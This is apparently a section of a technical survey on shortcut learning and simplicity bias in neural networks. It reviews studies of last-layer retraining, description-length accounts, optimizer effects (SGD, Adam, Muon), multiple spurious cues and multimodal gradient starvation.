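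Ye and colleagues prove that, after long training and with the core noise smaller than the spurious noise, the error after retraining is at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the best possible. If the core noise is half as large as the spurious noise, the error is at most 25% above the best possible. When the core noise is larger, they prove under some technical conditions that the error stays above the best possible, by a margin that can grow with the same ratio. These results cover only differences in reliability, because both features in the model are linear and equally simple to use.

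They tested the prediction on pretrained networks by flipping some of the labels. They compared decoding accuracy before and after standard training on dominoes with photos as the core feature, using 25 combinations of noise levels. Training raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the photos were more reliable than the digits and lowered it by up to 12 points when the digits were. On Waterbirds, where the background is wrong 5% of the time, training raised worst-group accuracy after retraining by 1.8 points with clean labels but lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% of the labels flipped. It was already harmful with 6% flipped, just above the background's error rate.

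The networks had learned useful features from ImageNet, and training on the new data damaged them, so this case fits neither reading exactly. By the same criterion, last-layer retraining is poorly suited to Colored MNIST, because colour is the more reliable feature in its training data.

Ye and colleagues propose a remedy called freeze then train, which fixes the strongest directions of variation in the pretrained features, by default a quarter of the final feature list, and trains the rest as usual. On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining was 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for standard training. With clean labels, it was slightly worse, at 94.5% against 95.0%. Keeping all the features fixed did even better at 10% noise (93.1%), so the method seems to work mainly by limiting the damage that training does to pretrained features. It is less useful for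 a network without good pretrained features.

### Features that respond to both

A final layer can only reweight the internal features it receives. If one of them responds to both the core and the spurious feature, no weight on it can keep the core feature and drop the spurious one.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) looked for such cases in skin lesion photographs. In the training data, coloured patches are attached to the skin in 46% of benign cases and in none of the malignant ones. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, then retrained its final layer on balanced data.

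| Group | Standard training | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Retraining greatly improved the detection of malignant lesions, but the network now misclassified more than a fifth of the benign lesions without a patch. Le and colleagues mapped where each internal feature was active. Some features tracked only the lesion, and some tracked only the patch. Others tracked the lesion when it appeared alone but switched to the patch when one was present. Retraining set 96% of the final weights to zero but kept some of these mixed features.

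Le and colleagues conclude that retrained networks remain susceptible to spurious correlations. Their maps support this, though they warn that such maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not extend to other datasets. The accuracies are harder to interpret. A network that relied on the patch would have classified most malignant lesions with a patch as benign, but the network given standard training was equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without one. The shortage of malignant examples, 1,914 against 14,445 benign ones, probably explains more of the initial errors than the patch does. No real malignant image had a patch, so Le and colleagues added patches digitally, and the new final layer may have learned to recognise the editing. That would explain why, in both classes, the retrained network was more accurate on images with a patch than on those without.

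### Squaring this with total reliance

The decoding results are consistent with those of Shah and colleagues, who tested networks' outputs and mostly used cues that always predicted the label. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that networks trained on this kind of data relied entirely on the simple feature. Researchers who decoded features from networks trained from random weights on such data mostly found that the complex feature was weak or missing.

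Hermann and Lampinen have the clearest evidence that a feature can go unlearned. In their 32-bit task, they trained a decoder to read the hard feature from a network that also had access to an easy one. Decoding accuracy fell drastically as the easy feature became more predictive. A linear decoder might have missed a feature encoded nonlinearly, so they also tried a nonlinear decoder with 64 hidden units and 2,048 training examples, which did only slightly better. In a run where the easy feature predicted the label correctly 65% of the time and the hard one 90%, the easy feature could be decoded with about 75% accuracy before training began, and the hard feature could not be decoded at all. The network learned the easy feature first, then came to use the hard one.

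Networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR learn something about the photos, but less than they could. Tsoy and Konstantinov's decoder was at best about half as accurate at identifying the photo's class as a network trained on photos alone. Yunis probed the networks' middle layers and could extract much less about the photos from ordinary networks than from networks forced to avoid the weight directions that earlier networks had used.

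These results put the two readings at opposite ends of a scale. In between, a network can represent the complex feature so faintly that the final layer learns to give it little influence. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that this could happen when the network copies the simple feature many times into its internal features. Suppose nine internal features equal the simple cue, one equals the complex feature, and all ten equal the label (+1 or −1) in training. The max-margin classifier gives each of them a weight of 0.1, so the simple cue contributes 0.9 to the margin and the complex feature 0.1. If the simple cue then reverses, the margin becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and the classifier is wrong. Because the complex feature is still present, retraining the last layer would fix this example completely.

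Whether a network learns the complex feature also depends on how difficult that feature is. When the upper digit was always right, the Dominoes network learned something about a 7 or a 9 but apparently nothing about cars and trucks beyond what the control passed on. Overall, the evidence better supports outvoting for pretrained networks, and for networks trained from scratch on data with enough exceptions to the simple cue. It better supports the complex feature never being learned when a network is trained from scratch on a cue that never fails, especially if the complex feature is much harder. Most practical image classifiers start from pretrained weights and most real cues have exceptions, so outvoting is probably the more common problem in practice, except on tasks that need a feature that wasn't useful in pretraining.

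### Newer evidence and language models

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that refitting a network's final layer gave a significant gain only when the refitting data were better balanced than the main training data. They were testing whether last-layer retraining has a special ability to remove bias, which some researchers had suspected because it sometimes helped even when the refitting data had the same imbalance as the training set. Using two image datasets and two text datasets, they varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the main training data and the refitting data.

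A refitted network also did about as well on its worst group as a network trained in the standard way on data with the same balance as the refitting set. Across the different balances, the correlation between the two networks' worst-group results was above 0.9 on both Waterbirds and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The mix of examples used to train the final layer therefore matters much more than the mix used to train the rest of the network, as we would expect if the rest already represents the core feature. These networks were also all pretrained.

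The text results come from BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. MultiNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence contradicts another, and its spurious feature is negation words such as "never". CivilComments tests whether a model can detect toxic comments, and its spurious feature is mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. By refitting BERT's final layer, Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. The MultiNLI result was still 3 points below group DRO, and Hill and colleagues found that standard training beat every version of last-layer retraining they tried on that dataset. Their finding doesn't contradict the earlier gain, because they used data with the original group balance, but it makes MultiNLI a weaker case for outvoting than the image datasets. Izmailov and colleagues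 also report that BERT needs its pretraining to do well on MultiNLI.

For generative language models, the closest evidence concerns forgetting. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fast suppression of behaviour from a slower drift in the internal representation. It fine-tunes models on sequences from a grammar with some of its rules deleted, then fits a linear probe on sequences that use only the remaining rules and tests it on sequences that use the deleted ones. The probe can't learn the deleted rules from its training data, so high accuracy has to come from what the model still represents. The same design would suit studies of spurious cues, where a decoder trained on balanced data may learn the complex feature itself instead of reading it from the network. Nobody seems to have applied it to a large language model that learned to rely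 on a simple cue.

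## Do more data, longer training or another optimizer change which feature wins?

More data, longer training and a different optimizer can each change which feature a network relies on, but none of them reliably favours the core feature. More data favours whichever feature best predicts the training labels, which can be a spurious one. Longer training helped in some experiments and had no effect in others. Networks trained with Adam usually relied less on simple features than those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while results for Muon, a newer optimizer, are mixed. Most of the controlled experiments used small networks.

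### The cost of a feature in bits

Marty and colleagues treat learning as a compression problem. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of N examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit a model that predicts the labels, followed by enough information to correct its mistakes. The total cost of using model p is then

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible predictor. Marty and colleagues assume that a trained network approximates the model with the smallest total.

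Take some invented numbers. A colour cue costs 200 bits and gives the right label 90% of the time, while a shape feature costs 2,000 bits and is always right. A model that uses colour, and knows how reliable colour is, needs 0.47 bits per label for corrections, so its total is 200 + 0.47N. The total for shape is 2,000 however many labels there are. Colour is therefore cheaper up to about 3,800 examples, and shape is cheaper beyond that. The crossover moves if the cue is more or less reliable:

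| How often the cue is right | Extra bits per label | Examples at which shape becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | 2,200 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 3,800 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 6,300 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 22,300 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

The last row describes the data on which Shah and colleagues found that networks relied entirely on the simplest feature. If that feature always predicts the label, no number of extra examples can make up for the added complexity of the other feature.

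In a harder test, they used a cue that was right 95% of the time, and the networks still followed it after training on 40,000 examples. Correcting the cue's errors across that many labels would take about 11,500 bits, so the compression account fits only if describing the complex feature takes at least that many more bits than describing the cue.

A feature's description length can run to thousands of bits because of how Marty and colleagues measure it. They shuffle every feature except one and train networks on larger and larger samples of the data. They then add up how much worse each network predicts the next batch of labels than the final network does. An undecided network adds one bit per label, so a feature that takes 12,000 examples to learn could easily have a description length of 11,500 bits. The description length therefore measures how many examples a particular kind of network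 needs to learn a feature. It is useful for predicting which competing feature wins from how networks learn each one alone, but it doesn't explain why one feature takes more examples than another.

### Too little data and too much

To test the account, Marty and colleagues added a third feature, a watermark, to Colored MNIST. The images come from two environments with opposite colour codes. Red means a digit from 5 to 9 in one environment and a digit from 0 to 4 in the other. Each image's watermark is a 32-pixel pattern down its right edge, drawn from its environment's bank of random patterns. A network that memorises both banks can work out which colour code applies and then read the label from the colour.

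In one version, the watermark plays no part, the digit's shape always gives the label, and colour predicts it correctly on 75% of images. Fully connected networks with two hidden layers relied on colour when the training set was smaller than a minimum size, N_min, and on shape, the core feature, when it was larger.

In another version, the two environments are equally common, so colour alone does not help predict the label. Shape is right 85% of the time, and colour and watermark together are always right, but a network has to memorise 100 patterns to use them. The networks relied on shape at intermediate training-set sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more data. Beyond this second threshold, N_max, extra data makes the network less robust, because the watermark rule fails in any environment with unfamiliar watermarks. With the invented numbers above, if the watermark rule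 took 20,000 bits to describe, it would need fewer bits in total than an 85% reliable shape feature from about 29,500 examples.

Marty and colleagues varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points. The networks switched gradually, though, and used a mixture of features near each threshold, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

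N_min and N_max were measured on separate datasets, so no single series of networks passed from colour to shape to watermarks. The theory doesn't guarantee a range in which shape wins, either. If the watermark rule were simple enough, a network could go straight from colour to watermarks.

The account does suggest why pretrained networks do so much better. If a network already has features for recognising birds, it has little more to learn before it can use a bird-based rule, and a few hundred examples may be enough. That fits the Waterbirds results, where features from ImageNet did well without any training on Waterbirds.

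### More examples, same number of steps

The compression account assumes that training runs until the network stops improving. With a fixed number of steps, more data can make a network worse. Paren trained small transformers on the parity of nine hidden bits out of 18. This parity was the only feature in the data, and it always predicted the label correctly. One set of networks trained for 10,000 steps regardless of training set size, and another trained for a number of steps proportional to that size.

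| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training accuracy | 10,000 steps: test accuracy | Scaled steps: training accuracy | Scaled steps: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the training set. With 80,000 it couldn't even fit the training set in the time it had. Given ten times as many steps, it learned the feature perfectly. (The two schedules are identical at 8,000 examples, so the gap in that row is only variation between runs.)

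The slowdown came from the variety of the examples as well as from seeing each one less often. On a harder 22-bit feature, transformers trained on 240,000 examples reached 77.1% training accuracy, while those trained on 24,000 reached 90.4%. The group with more data took ten times as many steps, so both groups saw each example equally often. Paren got better results by training on a tenth of the data for most of the run and on all of it only at the end.

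Transformers trained for a fixed number of steps also did best on a smaller dataset when two features competed. So if an experiment varies only dataset size, a network that needed more training steps can look like one that prefers the simple cue.

### What SGD, Adam and Muon do with a gradient

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, usually with momentum, which adds a fading sum of earlier gradients. A weight whose gradient stays a hundred times smaller than another's therefore moves a hundred times more slowly.

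Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It moves the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. A weight with a small but steady gradient therefore moves about as fast as one with a large steady gradient. Without the averaging, Adam would move each weight by a fixed amount, in a direction set by the gradient's sign.

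Muon treats a layer's weights as a single matrix and uses the singular value decomposition, or a fast approximation to it, to give every direction in the momentum update the same strength. Adam instead evens out the sizes of the updates to individual weights.

The choice of optimizer changes how much the smaller feature contributes in the linear model with inputs (4y, y). Under gradient descent the weights grow in the ratio 4 to 1, and the smaller feature supplies 1/17 of the margin. Under Adam both weights grow at the same speed, and the smaller feature's share rises to 1/5. If the larger feature then changes sign on an example with a margin of 5, the logit for the true label is −3 under Adam and −4.4 under gradient descent. The model trained with Adam still misclassifies the example, because the larger input counts four times as much even when the weights are equal. Muon would leave the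 ratio at 4 to 1, because the two features always change together in these data and form a single direction.

### Adam against SGD

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues prove in *The Rich and the Simple* that the choice between these rules can determine whether a network learns a straight or bent decision boundary. Their data have two informative inputs. Negative examples form one cluster on the left, and positive examples form two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary is a V that opens around the negative cluster, but a vertical line, which uses only the first input, does nearly as well.

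One analysis uses a network with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and unlimited data. After training by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, every hidden unit points along the first input, so the boundary is straight. With sign-based updates, the units that push the output up point diagonally, some upwards and some downwards, and the boundary bends. This happens because the gradient for the second input is weaker but almost never exactly zero, and the sign rule turns it into a full-sized step.

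The proof uses a linear loss, whose slope stays the same however confident the network becomes. No example loses its learning signal, so gradient starvation cannot occur, yet gradient descent still settles on the simple boundary. Here the preference comes from the update rule itself. In the simulations, which used ordinary cross-entropy loss or the exact gradient, the bent boundary was only slightly better, with Adam's test accuracy 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than gradient descent's. Adam doesn't always help, though. Pezeshki and colleagues found that switching to it did not bring back the curved boundary in their crescents example.

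The differences are larger on some standard datasets with spurious features. The table shows worst-group accuracy, except in the last row, which is ordinary test accuracy.

| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | 43.7% | 69.6% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, digit right on 95% of images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Boolean features | 89.6% | 97.9% |

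Adam's gain over SGD on Waterbirds and CelebA is smaller than the variation between runs. The gain is large on the two text datasets, but Vasudeva and colleagues tried only one learning rate for SGD there, and researchers normally train language models with Adam-type optimizers. Some of the gap may therefore come from poorly tuned SGD.

On MNIST-CIFAR, the networks started from random weights. Those trained with Adam still misclassified most images where digit and photo disagreed, but they had learned more about the photos than those trained with SGD. After last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy was 84.7% with Adam and 71.0% with SGD. The decoding results of Kirichenko and colleagues on similar data suggest that SGD can do better, so the comparison may overstate Adam's advantage.

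The Boolean dataset has 50 inputs. One input matches the label 90% of the time, and a more complicated function of eight others always matches it. The 8-point gap in the table comes from one weight initialization scheme. With three other schemes, the gap was 1.7 to 3.1 points, mostly because SGD did better.

Longer training widened the difference between Adam and SGD on this dataset. Both learned the cue early. By the end of training, after 80,000 passes through the data, Adam's accuracy had risen to 99.2% and its networks had largely lost the information about the cue. SGD's accuracy stayed at 89.5%, and the cue was as easy to decode as before. Longer training did not help SGD here, although in simulations, networks that see fresh examples at every step eventually learn XOR despite a shortcut.

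### One feature at a time, or all together

If Adam and Muon spread learning more evenly across features, they should also learn spurious features that SGD would not. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) tests this with handwritten digits. Each training image contains one extra pixel whose position reveals the label. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath trained a small convolutional network with SGD and with Muon, then tested it on plain digits and on digits with the pixel in the wrong place.

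SGD reached higher peak accuracy than Muon on plain digits when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. At the standard brightness, when digit and pixel disagreed at the end of training, the SGD network mostly followed the digit and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel.

Dragutinović and colleagues explain this with results for two-layer linear networks with small starting weights. Gradient descent learns the directions in the data one at a time, strongest first, and the time to learn a direction of strength s is proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon strengthens all directions at the same speed, so it finishes the weak ones first, in a time proportional to √s. Early in training, gradient descent therefore relies on the strongest feature alone, while Muon relies on a mixture. Relying on the strongest feature helps if that feature is the core one and hurts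 if it is spurious.

The pixel is the simpler cue, in the sense that a linear rule can detect it perfectly, but when it is faint, the digit is far more prominent. The experiment therefore shows that simplicity is a poor guide to what SGD learns first when prominence differs this much. It doesn't show that SGD favors a complex feature over an equally prominent simple one.

The comparison also takes each network at the point in training when it did best on digits without the pixel. The SGD network started to rely on the pixel at about that point, and training it for longer increased that reliance. Stopping at the right time would require a test set without the pixel, which someone who didn't know about the pixel wouldn't have.

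SGD's simplicity bias, which makes it learn features one at a time, can also help a network find a rule that generalises. The same researchers trained small transformers to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers, using steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The transformer trained with SGD could then continue sequences with a step of −2, which it had not seen in training, almost as well as those with a step of 2. The one trained with Muon did poorly on the new step, apparently because it had learned the steps more separately.

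### Inputs that have nothing to do with the label

A network can also memorise its training examples instead of learning a complex feature. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 8,192 examples, each with 3,124 inputs. In one of their tasks, only 80 inputs matter and there is no spurious cue. The other 3,044 are either noise or encode patterns unrelated to the label. The examples are grouped by difficulty, and in the hardest group, which makes up half the data, knowing up to three of the relevant factors still leaves the label at even odds.

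Zhang and Liu tried 20 optimizer configurations, and all scored between 49.9% and 50.5% on that stage. They then froze the first-layer weights attached to the irrelevant inputs at their random starting values. The network still received those inputs but could no longer adapt to them.

| Accuracy on the hardest stage | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.2% | 50.4% | 49.9% |
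| Ordinary training, irrelevant inputs blanked at test time | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Weights on irrelevant inputs frozen | 70.6% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Irrelevant inputs blanked throughout | 83.1% | 79.7% | 72.8% |

Blanking the irrelevant inputs after training didn't help, so the damage happened during training. This resembles the model of Puli and colleagues, in which noise inputs let a classifier fit the exceptions to a cue without learning the reliable feature. Noise inputs correlate slightly with the labels by chance, and the sum of the squared correlations is proportional to the number of noise inputs divided by the number of examples. More data therefore weakens the tendency to memorise.

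Freezing also removed 97% of the network's trainable weights, and Zhang and Liu did not compare it with freezing an equal number of other weights, so some of the gain may come from having fewer weights to fit. In another task, blanking every input except the relevant ones left the hardest stage at 51–52%, so irrelevant inputs are not the only obstacle.

Freezing the weights on the noise inputs also changed the ranking of the optimizers. In a task with three rules, the rarest of which applies to 10% of examples, Muon scored 67.6% on the rare cases, SGD with momentum 55.6% and Adam 56.0%. When Zhang and Liu froze those weights, Muon scored 84.4%, SGD 84.9% and Adam 88.6%. The rare rule still applied to 10% of examples, so Muon's earlier advantage seems to have depended on how each optimizer handled noise.

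Muon also relied on a spurious cue more than the other optimizers in one task and less than them in another. When the label was a majority vote of 17 weak signs, and one stronger cue agreed with it 90% of the time in training, Muon was right on 24.7% of the examples where the cue was wrong, compared with 35.7% for SGD and 38.3% for Adam. In the task with three rules, where the cue agreed with the label only about 65% of the time, Muon had the highest accuracy on such examples, at 83.4%.

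Adam was not generally better at learning complex features either. With no cue and no irrelevant inputs, all three optimizers learned parities of up to eight factors almost perfectly. At ten factors, SGD with momentum reached 84.8%, Adam 78.1% and Muon 75.0%, though Muon might have done better with a lower learning rate than the researchers tried.

### Noise in the inputs themselves

Noise can also make a simple function the best answer on the training data. Suppose the target is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, and each input bit has a 25% chance of being flipped before the network sees it. Even when the network sees 1 for all three bits, the probability that they were all originally 1 is 0.75³, or 42%, so the best guess is always 0. A network that always answers 0 hasn't learned the target, but it is right 87.5% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible on its training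 distribution.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, trained small transformers on this kind of data, with noisy inputs and correct labels, and tested them on clean inputs. The transformers did well on majority votes over an odd number of bits, where the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. They also learned parities more often than LSTMs did. Both functions are unusual, however, because the best guess from noisy bits is the same function as the target.

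Peters and colleagues trained transformers on noisy data from 3,200 random functions of a few bits. The transformers usually failed to learn the functions, even though the models' accuracy on the noisy data was close to the best possible. The paper measures a function's complexity by its sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the output if flipped. For random functions, the best predictor from noisy inputs is on average less sensitive than the target.

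That result alone doesn't show a simplicity bias, since any learner that minimises its training loss would prefer the better predictor. So the researchers built a case where the target and a much less sensitive function are about equally accurate on noisy data. The transformers converged on the simpler, less sensitive function, while the LSTMs memorised the training set. When the researchers added a loss term that penalised low sensitivity, the transformers could learn the target, but only if the penalty had about the right strength.

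The failures require fairly high noise rates, and the noise consists of independent random flips, so it's unclear how much of this applies to errors in ordinary text. Architecture also mattered in Paren's experiments with wrong labels, where transformers resisted the noise better than fully connected networks but had more trouble with features that depend on many bits.

### Minority share compared with the optimizer

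Vasudeva and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with each optimizer on MNIST-CIFAR data where the digit predicted the wrong class in 1% or 5% of images. Their results allow a rough comparison between the effect of the optimizer and the effect of the number of these exceptions.

| Optimizer | Digit wrong on | Worst-group accuracy | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1% | 0.0% | 60.4% |
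| SGD | 5% | 0.8% | 71.0% |
| Adam | 1% | 0.2% | 71.4% |
| Adam | 5% | 14.2% | 84.7% |

Switching from SGD to Adam improved the internal features by 11 to 14 points, and raising the minority share from 1% to 5% improved them by 11 to 13. The network's own predictions improved much only when both changes were made, and accuracy on the worst group still stayed below 15%. Using a larger network, ResNet-34, did not help.

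The size of this effect depends on how prominent the features are, and no experiment here varied prominence, data size, minority share and optimizer together. Hardly any used large networks. Marty and colleagues used two hidden layers, Zhang and Liu used one, and Paren and Peters and colleagues used small transformers on strings of bits. The largest networks were the pretrained image and text models of Vasudeva and colleagues, and the choice of optimizer made no clear difference for the image models.

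Dragutinović and colleagues point out that SGD is too unstable to train language models at their current scale, so testing it there may not be practical. Developers already use Muon for such models, including DeepSeek-V4. SGD's tendency to learn one feature at a time may therefore matter mostly in smaller models.

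## How much do failures on real data owe to this effect?

On current evidence, the effect accounts for only a modest part of failures on real data. Networks clearly rely on easy cues in real photographs and text, and researchers call many of the resulting failures "shortcut learning". But few studies show that an easy cue kept a network from learning something harder. The best evidence that this happens comes from photographs with artificial cues added and from networks that combine several kinds of input. For language models, the studies so far show only that a model used a cue.

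### Three checks

To show that an easy cue blocked a harder feature, a study needs to establish three things:

- Researchers can change the cue without changing the rest of the input, so they can measure how much the network relies on it.
- A network can learn the harder feature from the same amount of data when the cue is missing. Otherwise the feature may simply be too hard, or the dataset too small.
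- Removing or weakening the cue in the training data makes the network learn the harder feature.

MNIST-CIFAR passes all three because Shah and colleagues designed it to. Waterbirds is less clear because, although Hermann and colleagues could change the birds and the backgrounds separately, the dataset may be too small for a network that starts from random weights to learn the birds at all.

Passing all three checks doesn't identify gradient starvation as the cause, because a head start for the easy cue or a preference for large margins would produce the same pattern. Researchers have to measure the learning signal itself to tell these causes apart.

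Measuring reliance is also harder when an image contains many cues. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks on photographs of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues added. Changing one cue rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed predictions revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the logit revealed all eight cues.

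### Several shortcuts in one photograph

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to measure reliance on two shortcuts at once. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The shortcuts are the background and an object beside the car. Each matches the label in 95% of training images, independently of the other, so both mismatch the label in only 0.25%.

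The table shows how far accuracy falls when one or both cues are wrong. Li and colleagues ran group DRO, which trains on the worst group, with labels for one cue or both.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Drop, background wrong | Drop, object wrong | Drop, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
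| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Suppressing the background cue more than doubled the harm from a misleading object, and suppressing the object cue doubled the harm from a misleading background. At first sight, the network seems to have learned one cue only once the other was suppressed, which would be gradient starvation in reverse.

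The training record doesn't support that reading, because the standard network learned the object soon after it learned the background. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background on 82.6% of balanced test images and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. By Qiu and colleagues' formula, a cue that fails on 5% of examples leaves about 19% of the original signal, so we would expect the cue to delay learning of the object but not prevent it.

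Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. When they overlaid a similar watermark on every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. All the models they tested lost accuracy, by 10.7 points on average.

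The ResNet-50 clearly uses the watermark, but it is less clear that the watermark kept it from learning what cartons look like. Without the watermark, the network recognised only 48% of cartons, well below its overall accuracy, but cartons may just be hard to recognise. Training a network on the same photographs with the watermarks removed would settle the question.

Suppressing one cue had much smaller side effects on ImageNet, where Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer. Training on images with altered textures increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three images out of the 50 validation images per class. The accuracy lost to a mismatched background rose from 5.2 to 5.7 points.

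### Why suppressing one cue exposes another

Alavi offers a simpler explanation for the UrbanCars pattern. In a linear model with unlimited data and features that fail independently, the best contribution of each feature to the logit is log(r/(1 − r)), where r is how often the feature is right. This doesn't depend on the other features, so removing one leaves the weights on the rest unchanged, but the removed feature no longer helps to offset a misleading one.

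Suppose the background and the object each predict the label correctly 95% of the time, as in UrbanCars, and the car's shape does so 90% of the time (an invented figure). They contribute 2.94, 2.94 and 2.20, respectively. The table shows the output margin when the shape points to the correct label.

| Misleading cues | Margin using everything | Margin without the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.09 | 5.14 |
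| Background only | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| Object only | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Both | −3.69 | −0.75 |

Without the background, the model misclassifies images with a misleading object, even though it gives the object no more weight than before. The worst case still improves, from −3.69 to −0.75. Alavi proves that within this model the worst group never gets worse as training neutralises more cues, although individual groups can.

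Alavi tested this on cat and dog photographs with four artificial cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the label on 95% of images. A ResNet-18 was trained from random weights on 8,000 images, with every possible subset of the cues randomised in turn. Of the statistically significant accuracy changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. Subtracting a cue's measured effect from each image's margin gave predicted changes that had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ones, so the network may also have learned other cues better.

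The same experiment is the clearest case of blocked learning on photographs. With standard training, the network reached 99.2% accuracy on ordinary test images and 0% when all four cues were misleading. Using the animals alone, a network can reach about 73%. When Alavi randomised all four cues in training, worst-group accuracy rose to 70.9%, close to that limit. So the cues can be changed independently, the harder feature can be learned from the same images, and neutralising the cues lets the network learn it.

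The network used all four cues, so no single cue blocked the others. Together they predicted almost every label, which left little to gain from learning the animal. If the cues fail independently, at least two of the four are wrong on only 1.4% of images, or roughly 110 of the 8,000. Real datasets can also contain several overlapping cues, each with its own exceptions, and those exceptions provide less signal for learning the intended feature than a study of one cue would suggest.

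Little is known about how cues interact in natural images. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that a weak shortcut next to a strong one may make a network rely less on the strong one, but calls for more study of the interaction.

### Networks with several kinds of input

A network that combines sound and video, or text and images, usually has a separate encoder for each input. A shared final stage combines the encoders' features, and one loss trains the whole network. If one input is quicker to learn, it raises the joint margin m, which shrinks the factor 1/(1 + e^m) in every encoder's gradient. The slower encoder can then stop receiving a useful gradient before it has learned much.

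Suppose the sound alone would give an example a margin of 3 and the video alone a margin of 1. When the encoders are trained separately, the example's gradient is scaled by 0.047 for the sound encoder and 0.269 for the video encoder. When they are trained together, the factor is 0.018 for both. Joint training therefore reduces the video encoder's gradient signal by over 90% and the sound encoder's by about 60%.

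Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning*, derive this reduction for both encoders and measure it on CREMA-D, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions. The gradient reaching the audio encoder was smaller in joint training than when the encoder trained alone, and the gap widened in the middle of training. Audio was the stronger input, yet its encoder still ended up worse than one trained on audio alone, so the effect isn't limited to a strong input starving a weak one. The derivation assumes that the other input points to the right label. When it points to the wrong one, the joint loss increases the gradient to each encoder, as it does on exceptions to a cue.

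The shared loss contributes the same factor to both encoders' gradients, so it can't by itself explain why one gradient is larger. *RollingQ* (2025) tracked the gradients of the audio and video encoders in a transformer, on CREMA-D and a second dataset. The audio gradient rose sharply in the middle of training, when attention began to concentrate on one input. Both gradients later fell as the loss fell, but the weaker input's gradient never overtook the other's. Here the gap seems to come from attention, as in Zhao and Du's study of language models, and the falling loss then keeps the weaker encoder from catching up.

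A small gradient late in training is weak evidence of starvation, because any network that fits its data has one. The question is whether the gradient shrank before the encoder had learned what it could. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* tests this on graphs of linked items, such as products that each have a text description and a picture. In its theory, the gradient that reaches the weaker encoder is at most proportional to the joint error times α^L, where L is the number of layers that average each item with its neighbours and α is the share of its own features that an item keeps at each layer. With α = 0.5 and two layers, averaging alone cuts this bound to a quarter before any competition between inputs begins. Only the further reduction from the shrinking joint error is gradient starvation in the usual sense.

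The researchers then corrupted the stronger input at test time, so the network had to depend on the weaker one. They compared a network trained with one shared loss to one that also had a separate loss for each input. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, out of 100.

| Dataset | Shared loss, both inputs intact | Shared loss, stronger input corrupted | Separate losses, both inputs intact | Separate losses, stronger input corrupted |
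|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 53.00 | 8.31 | 53.47 | 11.02 |
| Grocery | 81.23 | 12.43 | 80.77 | 40.26 |
| Toys | 80.91 | 37.72 | 81.47 | 56.04 |
| Reddit-M | 84.36 | 49.86 | 83.49 | 60.13 |

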